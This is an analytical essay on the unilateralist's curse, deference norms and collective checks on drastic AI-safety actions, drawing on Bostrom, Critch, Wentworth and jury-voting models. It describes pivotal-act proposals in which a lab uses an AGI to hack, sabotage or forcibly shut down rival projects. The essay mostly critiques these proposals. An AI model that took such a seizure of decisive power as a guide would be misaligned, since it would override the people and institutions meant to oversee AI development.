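# Deference Norms and Collective Procedures Against Unilateral Action for AI Safety

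## Why well-meaning actors take drastic steps too often

A unilateral safety action is a drastic step that a person, laboratory or state takes alone, believing it will make the world safer from artificial intelligence (AI). Examples would be an engineer wiping her employer's most dangerous model, or a government disabling a foreign data centre because it fears what is being trained there. Nobody else has a say beforehand, and some of these steps could not be undone.

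The most ambitious version is the pivotal act, a single action large enough to end the danger from other AI projects. Its proponents usually imagine using advanced AI to carry it out. In the standard example, one team is first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people), gets it to follow instructions safely, and uses it to shut down every other AGI project by force. The team might hack into its competitors' systems and destroy their data, send out tiny machines to wreck their chips, or demonstrate its power and threaten to use it. Supporters often call this "burn all GPUs", after the processors that AI runs on, and some add that they mean the phrase as a measure of the power required, not as a plan.

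The argument for a pivotal act is that AGI could kill everyone if its builders get its goals wrong. Even if the first team gets them right, a less careful team will follow within months or years, and one failure is enough, so the first team must stop the rest while it still can. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, accepts the danger but rejects this conclusion. He argues in *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that many people and institutions could put the world on a safer path through many separate acts. The term's meaning has also drifted. Participants in the online discussion *pivotal acts means something specific* complained that people apply it to anything that delays AGI by a few years, even though a delay ends the danger only if somebody has a plan for using the time.

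This literature considers states as well as laboratories. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a possible American national project that races to build advanced AI and then takes unilateral control of AI development worldwide. They think the attempt would be unacceptably dangerous and favour an internationally coordinated halt. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that states will disable rivals' threatening AI projects before they succeed, partly because they fear domination and partly because they fear the rival will lose control of what it builds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) starts from a similar fear, that anyone building an AI far beyond human ability threatens everyone, but proposes global enforcement under an agreement.

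Someone weighing a unilateral safety action has to estimate whether it would do more good than harm. If several people are making this estimate about the same action, and any of them can go ahead alone, honest and careful estimates are not enough to keep them from acting too often.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose that twenty countries can each cool the Earth by spraying sulphate aerosols into the atmosphere. Nineteen study the idea and decide against it. The twentieth thinks the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the temperature falls for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this example to introduce the term "unilateralist situation", in which each member of a group can carry out, or block, an initiative whatever the others think. The unilateralist's curse is that harmful actions happen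 too often in such situations, because the most optimistic estimate determines whether someone acts.

In their model, N actors consider the same action. Its true value, V*, is its contribution to the common good, which is the same whoever carries it out. Nobody knows V*, so each actor relies on an estimate equal to V* plus a random error, independent of everyone else's, and acts if the estimate is above zero.

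Now let the action be harmful, so that V* is negative. An actor holds back as long as his error is too small to lift the estimate above zero, that is, as long as it is below −V*. Write F(−V*) for the probability of that. Since the errors are independent, the probability that all N actors hold back is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times, and the probability that at least one of them goes ahead is

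1 − F(−V*)^N.

Take V* = −1, with errors that follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The harm is then about as large as a typical error of judgment. F(1) is 0.841, so a single actor wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. With five actors deciding separately, the chance that all of them refrain is 0.841 to the fifth power, or 0.42, and the harmful action happens 58% of the time. (Bostrom and colleagues put the point where the risk passes one half at four actors. The exact figure for four is 49.9%.) Other values follow from the same formula:

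| True value of the action | One actor | Five actors | Twenty actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 84% | 99.9% |
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 97% |
| −2 | 2% | 11% | 37% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3% |

The curse is strongest for moderately bad actions, which a sincere person could easily mistake for good ones. In this model, actors are fairly unlikely to carry out a plainly terrible action, but only because their errors are small relative to the harm. If the standard deviation of the errors doubles, the probability that at least one of five actors carries out an action worth −2 rises from 11% to 58%. Informed people disagree over whether a pivotal act would save the world or help to end it, so the larger spread seems the safer assumption for such acts.

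*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, proves that the risk of someone taking a harmful action approaches certainty as the number of actors grows, unless errors have an upper limit too low to make the action look good. The group is much less likely to miss a good action. If the action is truly worth +1, all five actors would have to wrongly decide against it, which happens about once in ten thousand cases.

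Every actor in the model wants what is good for everybody, and they disagree only about what that is. This makes the curse different from the more familiar worry about an AI race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two developers competing for a prize that goes almost wholly to the winner. A catastrophe would hurt both of them whoever caused it, so the harm cancels out of each one's decision about when to deploy, and a bigger catastrophe does nothing to slow them down. Tan's remedies are legal liability and sharing the prize, which change what the developers stand to gain or lose. They would do much less about the curse, because a well-meaning actor already counts the harm to others in full but has misjudged its size.

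The curse also doesn't require biased individuals. In the model, each actor is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. The group is biased because of how it picks an estimate to act on. With five actors and V* = −1, the average of their estimates will tend to lie near −1, but the highest will on average be about +0.16, and in a unilateralist situation the highest estimate determines whether anyone acts. A habit of caution helps less than one might hope. If everyone underrates the action by a full point, their behaviour matches the row for −2 in the table, and the chance that at least one of twenty actors goes ahead is still 37%.

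The same effect occurs in auctions, where economists call it the winner's curse. When bidders for an oil field each estimate its value, the one with the highest estimate wins and probably pays too much. Unlike a unilateral actor, whose mistake can harm others, the overoptimistic bidder loses his own money.

These percentages follow from assumptions, and nobody has measured them in AI laboratories. The most doubtful assumption is that errors are independent, since researchers at rival laboratories read the same papers and often used to work together. If their errors were identical, five laboratories would be no more dangerous than one, and the risk would stay at 16%. If their errors were partly shared, the risk would be between 16% and 58%. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that real actors have overlapping information and may not know how many others there are, and that accounting for this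 makes the model far more complicated.

Bostrom and colleagues also offer evidence from outside the model, in the form of historical cases they chose as illustrations. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it used up, so an enormous explosion might be possible. He decided to tell nobody. When war came, he concluded that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which on this account set off the British atomic project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it is too early to say whether his disclosure was a mistake. They are more confident that the landowner Thomas Austin made a mistake in 1859 when he imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia to hunt, which many others could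 have done but had not.

### When one actor can block

The same arithmetic produces the opposite error when an initiative needs everyone's agreement, because any one actor can block it, which is called spoiling. Suppose an agreement among five laboratories would truly be worth +1, and each laboratory has a 16% chance of judging it harmful. The chance that at least one refuses is then 58%. Good initiatives fail too often because the outcome depends on the most pessimistic estimate.

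Any signatory can block a treaty that all must ratify, and any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution. Some vetoes reflect national interest, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that others may come from an honest estimate that the resolution would do harm. This kind of spoiling matters for AI safety because the obvious way to stop one actor from going ahead alone is to give others a veto, but if everyone has a veto, worthwhile actions will be blocked too often.

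### How far the argument reaches

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the reasoning but doubts that it often matters in practice, because he thinks individual errors do limited damage where institutions have developed to absorb them. A single city could probably afford to spray sulphates, but it is hard to imagine one doing so over the world's objections, because international negotiation already forces countries to share their estimates. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, since later trials exist to catch the dangers. Markets benefit from people who back ideas that the majority thinks worthless. Armstrong's exceptions are small chances of enormous harm, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he places future AI in all three categories. He also observes that rare disasters leave little data,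 so people reach very different conclusions about them, which corresponds to a wide spread of errors in the model.

A more hostile reply draws on history. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom their contemporaries would have stopped, and that Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have stayed silent had he deferred to colleagues with the same clearance. The post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its case on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies suppressed dissent so heavily that some excess of unilateral action may have brought them closer to the right amount. The second point is more persuasive, but it also implies that a rule in favour of conformity could do harm in a laboratory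 whose staff are already afraid to speak up. The historical record is in any case a poor guide to pivotal acts, because a heretical book or a leaked document leaves other people free to respond, while forcibly ending all rival AI projects is meant to prevent them from responding.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a general remedy, the principle of conformity, under which actors in a unilateralist situation should lower their readiness to act or block alone until the group's bias disappears. Actors may still act, but each should behave so that, if everyone did the same, the group would carry out neither too many initiatives nor too few. Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to achieve this.

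One remedy is shared deliberation, in which the actors pool their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. In the example with V* = −1, if five actors average their independent estimates and act on the result, the chance of a harmful action drops from 58% to about 1%. But deliberation takes time, the actors may not know who the others are, and sometimes the disputed initiative is releasing the very information they would need to share. People also continue to disagree after seeing the same facts.

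Each actor can also adjust his own belief, which requires no communication. An experienced bidder at an auction knows that he will win only if everyone else valued the item less, so he bids lower. In a unilateralist situation, an actor's choice likewise matters only if nobody else acts, so he should estimate the action's value given that all the others considered it and declined. This estimate will be lower than his first, and he should act only if it is still above zero. How far above zero his first estimate must be depends on the number of actors. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people could carry out the full calculation.

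The last route changes what actors do without changing what they believe. Under a deference norm, an actor follows the group's judgment even where it privately disagrees; the paper's slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought." Even an arbitrary rule of deference helps. If only the tallest person able to act may decide, the risk in the example falls from 58% back to 16%, because one person can err instead of five, even though nobody has become wiser. Nobody would accept that rule, so Bostrom and colleagues suggest deferring to existing laws and customs or holding a majority vote. But if each country's laboratories obey national law, the decision passes to the country with the most optimistic government.

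All of these routes depend on other people taking them too. If one of the four shorter people ignores the tallest-decides rule and acts on his own estimate, the risk goes from 16% to 29%. General advice to conform is therefore not much protection against a drastic step, and people concerned with AI safety have looked to five more definite checks:

- Actors can read other people's restraint as evidence, lowering their opinion of a plan when others who could have carried it out did not.
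- A group can set a quota, the number of yes votes needed before an action may go ahead, at a majority or at unanimity.
- A group can submit its plan to external review, an examination by people who neither belong to it nor depend on it.
- Laboratories can make conditional commitments with one another or with governments, promises that take effect only if named others make or keep the same promise.
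- Researchers can restrict information hazards, true information whose spread could cause harm or help someone cause it, since one person is enough to publish a secret.

Anyone who designs or judges such a check has to ask whether people can make it work and who could exploit it. The second question is easy to forget when everyone in the model means well. In their earlier paper, Bostrom and colleagues imagine a cartel of mafia bosses, any one of whom could destroy it by leaving. If the bosses believe they serve the common good and defer to one another accordingly, the principle of conformity keeps the cartel together.

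## Deciding whether a plan should be put to others

Most decisions don't need anyone else's consent, and consulting rivals on every one would stall a laboratory's work. The unilateralist's curse arises only under certain conditions, and a person planning a drastic step can check for them before involving anyone else. The questions to ask are whether others could also take the step, whether they share the actor's goal, whether their errors are independent, whether anyone could undo the step, whether an institution already handles such decisions, and whether there is time to consult others.

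### What to check first

If only one actor could carry out a plan, there is no group for its most optimistic member to overrule, but that actor may still misjudge the plan. The chance of this was 16% in the earlier example with a true value of −1. It is also easy to count too few actors. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the means to act only because they considered the idea earlier and rejected it as bad. A laboratory that is the only one with a tool for wrecking its rivals' computers should therefore also count the laboratories that could have built one and decided against it.

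Other people's reluctance is informative only if they are trying to answer the same question. The model assumes that everybody wants what is best for all. Colleagues who keep quiet because disclosure would end their careers have not concluded that disclosure would be bad for the public.

When actors share errors, the unilateralist's curse is weaker, but so is the benefit of consulting each other. Suppose again that there are five actors and the true value is −1, but that half the variance of each actor's error comes from a common source, such as a paper they have all read. The chance that at least one goes ahead falls from 58% to about 41%. Averaging their estimates first reduces the risk only to about 10%, compared with about 1% when their errors are independent. If their errors are identical, consulting each other changes nothing. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*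 imagines a population in which nine people in ten take their opinions from one guru. Whatever he favours looks like the will of the majority, even if the remaining tenth follow many different teachers and all think him wrong. An actor whose colleagues all trained together should look for people outside that group to consult.

Being able to reverse a step is only a partial safeguard. Bostrom and colleagues note that undoing a mistake takes resources, that the damage may occur before anyone notices the mistake, and that actors who disagree may keep doing and undoing the same thing.

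Armstrong thinks institutions usually tame the unilateralist's curse, but an actor should ask whether the institution handling a decision could stop a bad one in time, because many existing institutions could not. His examples of exceptions are small risks of enormous harm, weak regulation and new technology. Scientists who altered flu viruses in risky ways defended the work with internal reviews and reviews by colleagues who had similar priorities, procedures that had developed around ordinary research hazards. Governments in the 1920s had no effective control over pollution, so nothing stopped leaded petrol. A large technology company can put a product into so many hands at once that lawmakers may be unable to take it back, whereas a small company's mistakes are easier to correct later through regulation.

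Armstrong warned about future AI systems, not those of 2016. Governments have since begun to build institutions for AI, but some proposals are weak. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a comment on a proposed American framework, points out that the official evaluator could not block a model's release, and that developers could release a model if its evaluation ran past a deadline.

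Consulting others takes time and can itself do harm. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm, had only minutes to decide. If the disputed step is to reveal information, consulting many people already reveals it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that an actor who can't hold a vote should predict how everyone able to act would vote, and follow that result.

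### Five cases

The table gives rough answers for five steps that people in AI safety might consider. The facts of a particular case could change any of these answers.

| Step | Could others do it? | Same goal? | Independent errors? | Reversible? | Institution? | Time to ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling a rival's project | Several laboratories and states | In part | In part | Barely | Courts at home, little abroad | Usually |
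| Publishing a dangerous finding | Everyone who knows it | Usually | In part | No | Some journals | Usually, but asking spreads it |
| Founding a safer laboratory | Many people | So they say | Often not | The company, but not its effect on the race | Very little | Months |
| Pausing one's own work | Each for itself | Matters little | Matters little | Yes | The laboratory's own management | Yes |
| Whistleblowing | Colleagues with access | Often not | Often not | No | Regulators and courts, in places | Usually |

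The case for consulting others is strongest when the plan is to disable a rival's project. Several actors could do it, informed people disagree widely about whether it would help, and nobody can call off the retaliation, even if the victim restores its files from a backup. The rival will vote no out of self-interest, so the people to ask are those who fear the same catastrophe and have no stake in which project wins.

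Decisions about publication fit the model most closely. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' invented examples, vaccine researchers accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one mentions it at a conference, and soon it is widely known. They all wanted to protect public health, and he could have asked his colleagues without telling anybody new. The real case of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, is less clear. In the late 1970s only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had kept it secret. The magazine's staff pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed that secrecy left nuclear policy to a security elite. The governments' silence was weak evidence against publication, since they had their own reasons for secrecy. Physicists without a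 government post would have been better to ask.

Founding a laboratory because one expects to be safer than the others fits the model less well. Tan calls this reasoning "benevolent preemption" and treats it as a unilateralist's curse, in which each founder trusts only himself with AGI and each new entrant speeds up the race. Tan's example is Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and, on Tan's account, has argued that it must be at the frontier to "maximize leverage" over the industry's safety standards. In the model an action has the same value whoever performs it, but a founder claims he would do it better. Each new laboratory can also add to the harm, even after somebody else has gone first. Both differences make outside advice more valuable, because the founder has to predict how careful his own organisation will be years later, under commercial pressure. Tan notes that in May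 2024 OpenAI disbanded its team devoted to keeping AGI safe, after both the team's leaders resigned. Armstrong defends entrepreneurs on the grounds that society gains when they back ideas most people think worthless, but that defence works best when a failed entrepreneur loses mainly his investors' money, so it is not much help here. People who considered founding such a laboratory and declined would be good advisers, and a founder has months to find them.

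A laboratory can pause its own work without anyone's permission. It can start again later, and no one else has to stop. The usual objection is that a less careful rival will take the lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines this objection with a model of two states that can each put safety first or race. Assuming a 15% chance of catastrophe, based on expert surveys, it finds how bad the catastrophe would have to be for each state to pause even while its rival raced. If the catastrophe would be that bad for both, both put safety first. The 15% is very uncertain, and a company may weigh catastrophe differently from a state, but the model shows that pausing alone can be in an actor's own interest. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, lists such restraint as one of three factors in developing AI safely, along with progress in safety research and the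 evaluation of risk. A pause becomes spoiling only if a joint project can't continue without the laboratory that stops.

Whistleblowing, like publication, can't be undone, but the right people to consult are different. An employee who finds that her laboratory is hiding a danger has little reason to defer to her colleagues' silence, since they may have helped to hide it and depend on the same employer. She still has reason to check her judgment with a lawyer or a regulator, and if she is wrong, a confidential report does less damage than a leak to the press. The law may give her little to rely on. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the whistleblower provisions in the proposed American framework depend on the term "severe risk", which the framework doesn't define. An employee could not be sure in advance that her concern qualified.

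### The mavericks' record

Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers is the hardest case for deference, because if the officials with access had voted on it, they would have told him to keep quiet. More generally, Bostrom and colleagues find it "not at all clear" that the world would have been better off if past decisions had followed the principle of conformity.

In *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, Hornbein argues from history that unilateral action usually does good. The examples are Petrov, Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, Harriet Tubman, who led slaves to freedom, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. Hornbein also points out that the 2013 version of the curse paper included a concession, missing from the 2016 version, that the principle of conformity might have told Galileo to obey the Church. Hornbein thinks people already conform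 too much, because they copy those around them, stay loyal to their friends and fear punishments that range from lost funding to execution. Finding better ways of doing things is already hard, and a principle of conformity would slow progress further. Where special caution is needed, as with weapons technology, Hornbein thinks that people already understand the dangers and that well-meaning individuals acting alone are a minor part of the problem.

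Even if people remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, a few enormous successes could outweigh many small failures. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the successes may have been rarer but more extreme. They also reply that the vote can include people who aren't able to act themselves. Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public. Widening the vote reconciles the principle with his case but makes it easy to abuse, because an actor who may choose the voters after forming his opinion can usually find some who agree with him.

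A better answer to Hornbein is to apply the questions above to the essay's own examples. Schindler and Tubman defied people who wanted to murder or enslave others, so they shared no goal with them. Petrov had no time to consult anyone. Semmelweis did face well-meaning opponents, but a hospital can try handwashing and stop if it fails. In Ellsberg's case, a commenter on the essay observes that most of those who kept the papers secret had taken part in the conduct the papers exposed. None of these people took an irreversible step against the judgment of informed people who shared their aim and whom they had time to ask. So although the examples are good evidence against a general duty to conform, they are weak evidence against deference limited to cases that meet the conditions.

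There are also reasons to think the conditions are now met more often. The effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways of doing good, overlaps heavily with AI safety. The commenter who wrote about the Pentagon Papers notes that most effective altruists joined the movement because they already had similar ideas of what is good. The model therefore fits them better than it fits Galileo and the Church. Bostrom and colleagues add that science now gives prizes for originality, so the old pressure against acting alone has weakened. One reader of Hornbein's essay advises, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally". This would keep the benefits of dissent, since people can keep arguing while they hold back from acting.

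Both sides can misuse the questions. Hornbein remarks that people mention the curse especially when they want to stop somebody else, and a manager could call a safety complaint "unilateral" to suppress it. A zealot can evade the questions by deciding that his critics have bad motives. Whoever designs a check could require the actor to write down his answers and his list of people to consult before he learns what those people think. They could also ask someone without a stake to judge whether the critics' goals really differ from the actor's.

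### The dispute over pivotal acts

Critch argued in 2022 that a laboratory does harm merely by intending a pivotal act. According to *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, rivals who learn of the plan will fear that the laboratory will destroy the world by mistake, and will rush to carry out their own version first. The laboratory also has to hire people willing to break into other companies and violate borders. Its chief executive would have to wonder whether one of them might steal the AI and use it against the company for a private cause.

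Critch thinks humanity should develop devices that can disable hardware in an emergency, but he objects to AI developers planning to be the ones who hold the power to shut down runaway AI. His alternative is a pivotal process, in which many actors each bring about part of the change. In his example, states and companies separately make the internet far more secure and install electromagnetic pulse emitters in their own territories to disable equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. He expects this to be safer because the world changes piece by piece, and easier because no single group alarms everyone else. He doesn't promise that humanity will solve the many coordination problems involved.

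John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, answered Critch with the example of gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Governments had not banned the work, even though the danger was plain and there were plenty of ideas for regulation. He saw no reason to expect governments to respond better to demonstrations of dangerous AI, where the problems are harder to see and far more money is at stake. He also complained that Critch had listed the costs of acting alone without comparing them with the difficulty of getting all the major governments to act together. He judged that aiming to act alone raises the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude", even allowing for everyone else's hostility.

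Wentworth was right to ask for the comparison, but his own estimate of two orders of magnitude is extreme. If acting alone is a hundred times more likely to succeed than joint action, joint action has at most a 1% chance, and less if acting alone might fail. He gave no calculation. About a year later he wrote that he should probably lose some credit for the comment, because the world had moved marginally closer to governments stopping AI work, though he still expected no ban.

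It is also unclear how easy acting alone would be. Others in the discussion pointed out that burning the world's processors would achieve little if factories could make new ones, and that every government would treat the laboratory as an enemy. Acting alone might require an AI able to defeat all the world's armed forces. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), holds that any AI powerful enough to prevent all other AGI is too powerful for weakness to keep it safe, and Critch agrees with him. If acting alone is easy, it will probably be easy for more than one laboratory, which makes the curse worse. One commenter proposed that a good team with a decisive lead should just weigh the risk that its AI is unsafe against the risk of waiting, and asked why teams would be systematically biased in doing so. The curse produces a bias even if each team judges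 without one, because the team that acts first will tend to be one that has underestimated the danger of its own AI.

Critch's argument also has gaps. Nobody has measured how much fear such intentions cause, and laboratories already have so many reasons to race that one more may add little. Yudkowsky replied that a pivotal process sounds mild only while it is vague, and asked who would monitor every computer in the world and what would happen to countries that refused. A laboratory that gives up its plans becomes less likely to cause a catastrophe itself, but somebody else may still build the dangerous system, so the overall risk may not fall.

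The fear argument is more persuasive when applied to states, because they have armies. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a country whose AI would by default let it overpower others, which might provoke a preventive war. One remedy is for the country to specify that its AI systems should respect other countries' sovereignty. But current training methods do not always produce the specified behaviour, and other governments would need to verify this commitment, which still poses unsolved technical problems.

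Yudkowsky's public demands have since become multilateral. He told the New York Times that he would call his book on the danger a success only if it contributed to an effective international treaty shutting AI down, as The Decoder reported in *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*. He called anything short of the treaty a "consolation prize on the way to death." In May 2026, MIRI (2026) also pointed to calls for an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. None of this shows that he now thinks joint action is likely.

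The evidence from 2026 on whether governments would cooperate is mixed. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), a newsletter, recommends a memo on promising signs from China, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that in September President Trump played down calls for a slowdown. The latter also discusses a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for the United States to first secure a lead and then use it to negotiate an international safety regime. It points out that this depends on Washington regarding such a regime as an important goal once it has the lead.

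A commenter on Critch's argument suggested a similar compromise for laboratories: build safe AGI, try to persuade governments to act, and act alone to shut down the other projects only if persuasion fails. Another replied that the laboratory might give up on persuasion so early that the plan amounted to acting alone. The laboratory alone would decide when to give up, using its own estimate of how long it could wait, so the unilateralist's curse would apply again to that decision. A laboratory that intends to keep this option open could ask outsiders to judge both the plan and the conditions for using it when it forms the plan. That will be well before the emergency that defenders of pivotal acts often imagine, in which a careless rival is one day behind and there is no time to ask anyone.

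## Treating other people's restraint as evidence

An actor who has no time to consult anyone, or can't do so without revealing the plan, may still know that other people could have taken the same step and did not. Perhaps they saw a problem that the actor missed. A simplified calculation shows which facts matter most in deciding how much weight their restraint deserves.

### What a refusal is worth

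Suppose that a drastic step is as likely to be good as harmful, and that everyone who studies it forms an impression that is right 75% of the time. Economists call such an impression a signal. An actor with a favourable signal should then be 75% confident that the step is good, or odds of three to one.

He updates these odds using Bayes' rule, multiplying them by the probability of seeing the new evidence if the step is good, divided by the probability of seeing it if the step is harmful. Someone who studies the same step and follows only her own signal will hold back 25% of the time if it is good and 75% if it is harmful, so each refusal cuts his odds to a third of what they were. One refusal makes them even, and four reduce them to one to 27, or a 3.6% chance that the step is good.

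This assumes that the others had the means to act and would have acted if they had thought the step was good. Suppose instead that each had an 80% chance of holding back whatever she thought of it, because she lacked the tools or feared losing customers. She would then hold back 85% of the time if the step is good and 95% of the time if it is harmful. Because these figures are so close, her silence is only weak evidence that the step is harmful, and after four such silences the actor would be about 66% confident that it is good.

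| Others who held back | All followed their own signals | Each had a 50% chance of holding back regardless | Each had an 80% chance of holding back regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| One | 50% | 68% | 73% |
| Two | 25% | 60% | 71% |
| Three | 10% | 52% | 68% |
| Four | 3.6% | 44% | 66% |

If a harmful act and a missed opportunity are equally bad, the actor should go ahead whenever he is more than 50% confident that the act is beneficial. Four refusals should stop him if the others followed their own signals, but not if each was 80% likely to hold back regardless of the signal. He sees four refusals in both cases, so he needs to find out why the others held back.

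Few people would treat the two mistakes as equally bad for a pivotal act. If a harmful act would be three times as bad as a missed opportunity, the actor needs to be more than 75% confident, and a single favourable signal isn't enough even if nobody else has considered the plan. Supporters of pivotal acts often think that inaction is the greater danger. If a missed opportunity would be three times as bad as a harmful act, the actor needs to be only 25% confident, and it would take three informative refusals to bring him clearly below that. A dispute about the stakes therefore changes how many refusals should stop him, but refusals still count as evidence.

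### Why the others held back

Journalists regularly have to judge what to infer from other journalists' decisions not to publish. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the more journalists have access to a sensitive document, the more likely one of them is to publish it. An editor might learn that three rival newspapers have the same leaked file and have not printed it. She has good reason to reconsider publishing if their editors concluded that it would endanger lives, but their restraint is almost no evidence of danger if they held back because they could not confirm that the file was genuine.

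Rotblat was in a similar position in 1939. He correctly assumed that other physicists were doing similar experiments and could release the same information. Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that some of them also kept quiet because they feared what would follow. But a physicist who had not yet noticed the extra neutrons would have been just as silent, so Rotblat could not tell from the others' silence whether he should speak.

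The refusals also have to be independent. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* gives the example of ten organisations that try to prevent mistreatment of AI systems whose mental states might matter morally. Each has a 90% chance of correctly judging whether a tricky proposal would help. If a proposal is harmful, the chance that at least one of the ten will approve of it is 65%. If one organisation approves and the other nine decline, the calculation above would put the chance that the lone supporter is right at about one in 43 million.

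Nobody should be that confident about a disputed policy question. If all nine decliners relied on one analysis that was 90% reliable, their refusals would count as one, and the supporter's estimate of being right would be 50%. Counting each refusal separately would greatly overstate the evidence from their restraint, and the error would grow with each additional person who relied on the same source.

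### If everyone reasons this way

We have so far assumed that the others follow only their own signals. But if they are as thoughtful as the actor, they will also have taken each other's behavior into account, which makes their restraint less informative.

Suppose five people decide one after another, and each knows that everyone before her declined. The first follows her own signal. The second has a favourable signal, but the first refusal lowers her confidence to 50%, so she holds back because she is unsure. She would also have held back with an unfavourable signal, so the third person learns nothing from her refusal. The third and fourth are in the same position as the second. The fifth sees four refusals, but only the first is informative. If his own signal is favourable, his confidence should be 50%, not the 3.6% he would get by counting all four refusals as independent evidence. Economists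 call this an information cascade.

If they all decide at once without seeing each other's choices, the reasoning is circular. Each actor should assume that nobody else acts, since only then is his choice decisive, and on the earlier figures he should hold back. But if the other four reason the same way and hold back whatever their signals, their restraint is not evidence about the step, so his confidence returns to 75% and he should act. If everyone follows that advice, restraint becomes informative again.

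The way out comes from research on juries by Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*. Where a conviction must be unanimous, any one juror can prevent it, much as any one actor can carry out a unilateral step. The solution is an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which nobody can do better by changing only his own choice. In the example with five actors, each holds back on an unfavourable signal and acts on a favourable one with some probability *a*. An actor with a favourable signal must be indifferent between acting and holding back, so his confidence, given that the other four held back, must be exactly 50%:

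3 × ((1 − 0.75*a*) / (1 − 0.25*a*))^4 = 1.

The 3 stands for his own favourable signal. The fraction compares how often another actor holds back when the step is good with how often she does so when it is harmful. The solution is *a* ≈ 0.43, so each actor should act on a favourable signal about 43% of the time. The same method gives the results for other numbers of actors:

| Actors | Each acts on a favourable signal | A harmful act happens | A good act happens | A harmful act happens if all follow their signals |
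|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 44% | 94% | 44% |
| 5 | 43% | 43% | 86% | 76% |
| 15 | 15% | 43% | 82% | 99% |

With five actors, the risk of a harmful act falls from 76% to 43%, but the chance of a good act also falls, from 99.9% to 86%. Unlike in the original curse, the risk doesn't keep growing with the number of actors, and it approaches about 42% in a very large group.

Counting both kinds of mistake, five actors in equilibrium still get the decision wrong 29% of the time, compared with 38% if they all follow their own signals. One person deciding alone would do better, at 25%, and a majority vote would do better still, at about 10%. A group that can communicate should therefore not rely on its members to guess what each other's silence means.

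In practice, signals vary in strength, and actors can choose to act only on the stronger ones. This has much the same effect as tossing a weighted coin, which nobody is likely to do when deciding whether to shut down AI development. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how strong a signal should be before an actor goes ahead, using a version of their model where actions have many possible values. The true values follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, and each actor's errors follow the same distribution. A lone actor should go ahead whenever his estimate is above zero. With two actors, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1, which is as large as a typical error.

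These higher thresholds make a large difference. If the true value is −1, four actors who use a threshold of zero carry out the harmful action 50% of the time. With a threshold of 1, they do so about 9% of the time, while an action truly worth +1 still happens 94% of the time. But these figures depend on strong assumptions. Everyone has to know how true values and errors are distributed, that the errors are independent, and that the others use the same threshold. An actor who expects the others to be careless would need a different threshold.

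Armstrong's less exact advice to large technology companies is that they shouldn't rely on their first judgment of a new product's costs and benefits, though they may still decide to go ahead after allowing for the unilateralist's curse.

The same reasoning can make people too ready to approve a plan that needs everyone's consent. A juror who thinks the defendant is innocent may reason that his vote matters only if all the others vote to convict, infer that they must have seen strong evidence of guilt, and vote to convict too. Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that larger juries may therefore convict an innocent defendant more often, even when the verdict must be unanimous. If laboratories with vetoes reasoned this way, they might all approve a joint plan that several of them privately thought was harmful.

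### Whether people do it

Economists have tested this kind of reasoning mostly on juries and auctions. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, put volunteers into groups of three or six and gave each person a private signal that was right 70% of the time. Some groups could convict by majority, and others only unanimously. Some could talk before voting.

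When conviction required a unanimous vote and nobody could talk, volunteers whose signal pointed to innocence still voted to convict 36% of the time in groups of three and 48% of the time in groups of six. The theory predicted 31% and 65%. Many people therefore set aside their own evidence when one vote can decide the outcome. The theory predicted the verdicts less well, because groups that needed unanimity wrongly convicted less often than groups that voted by majority.

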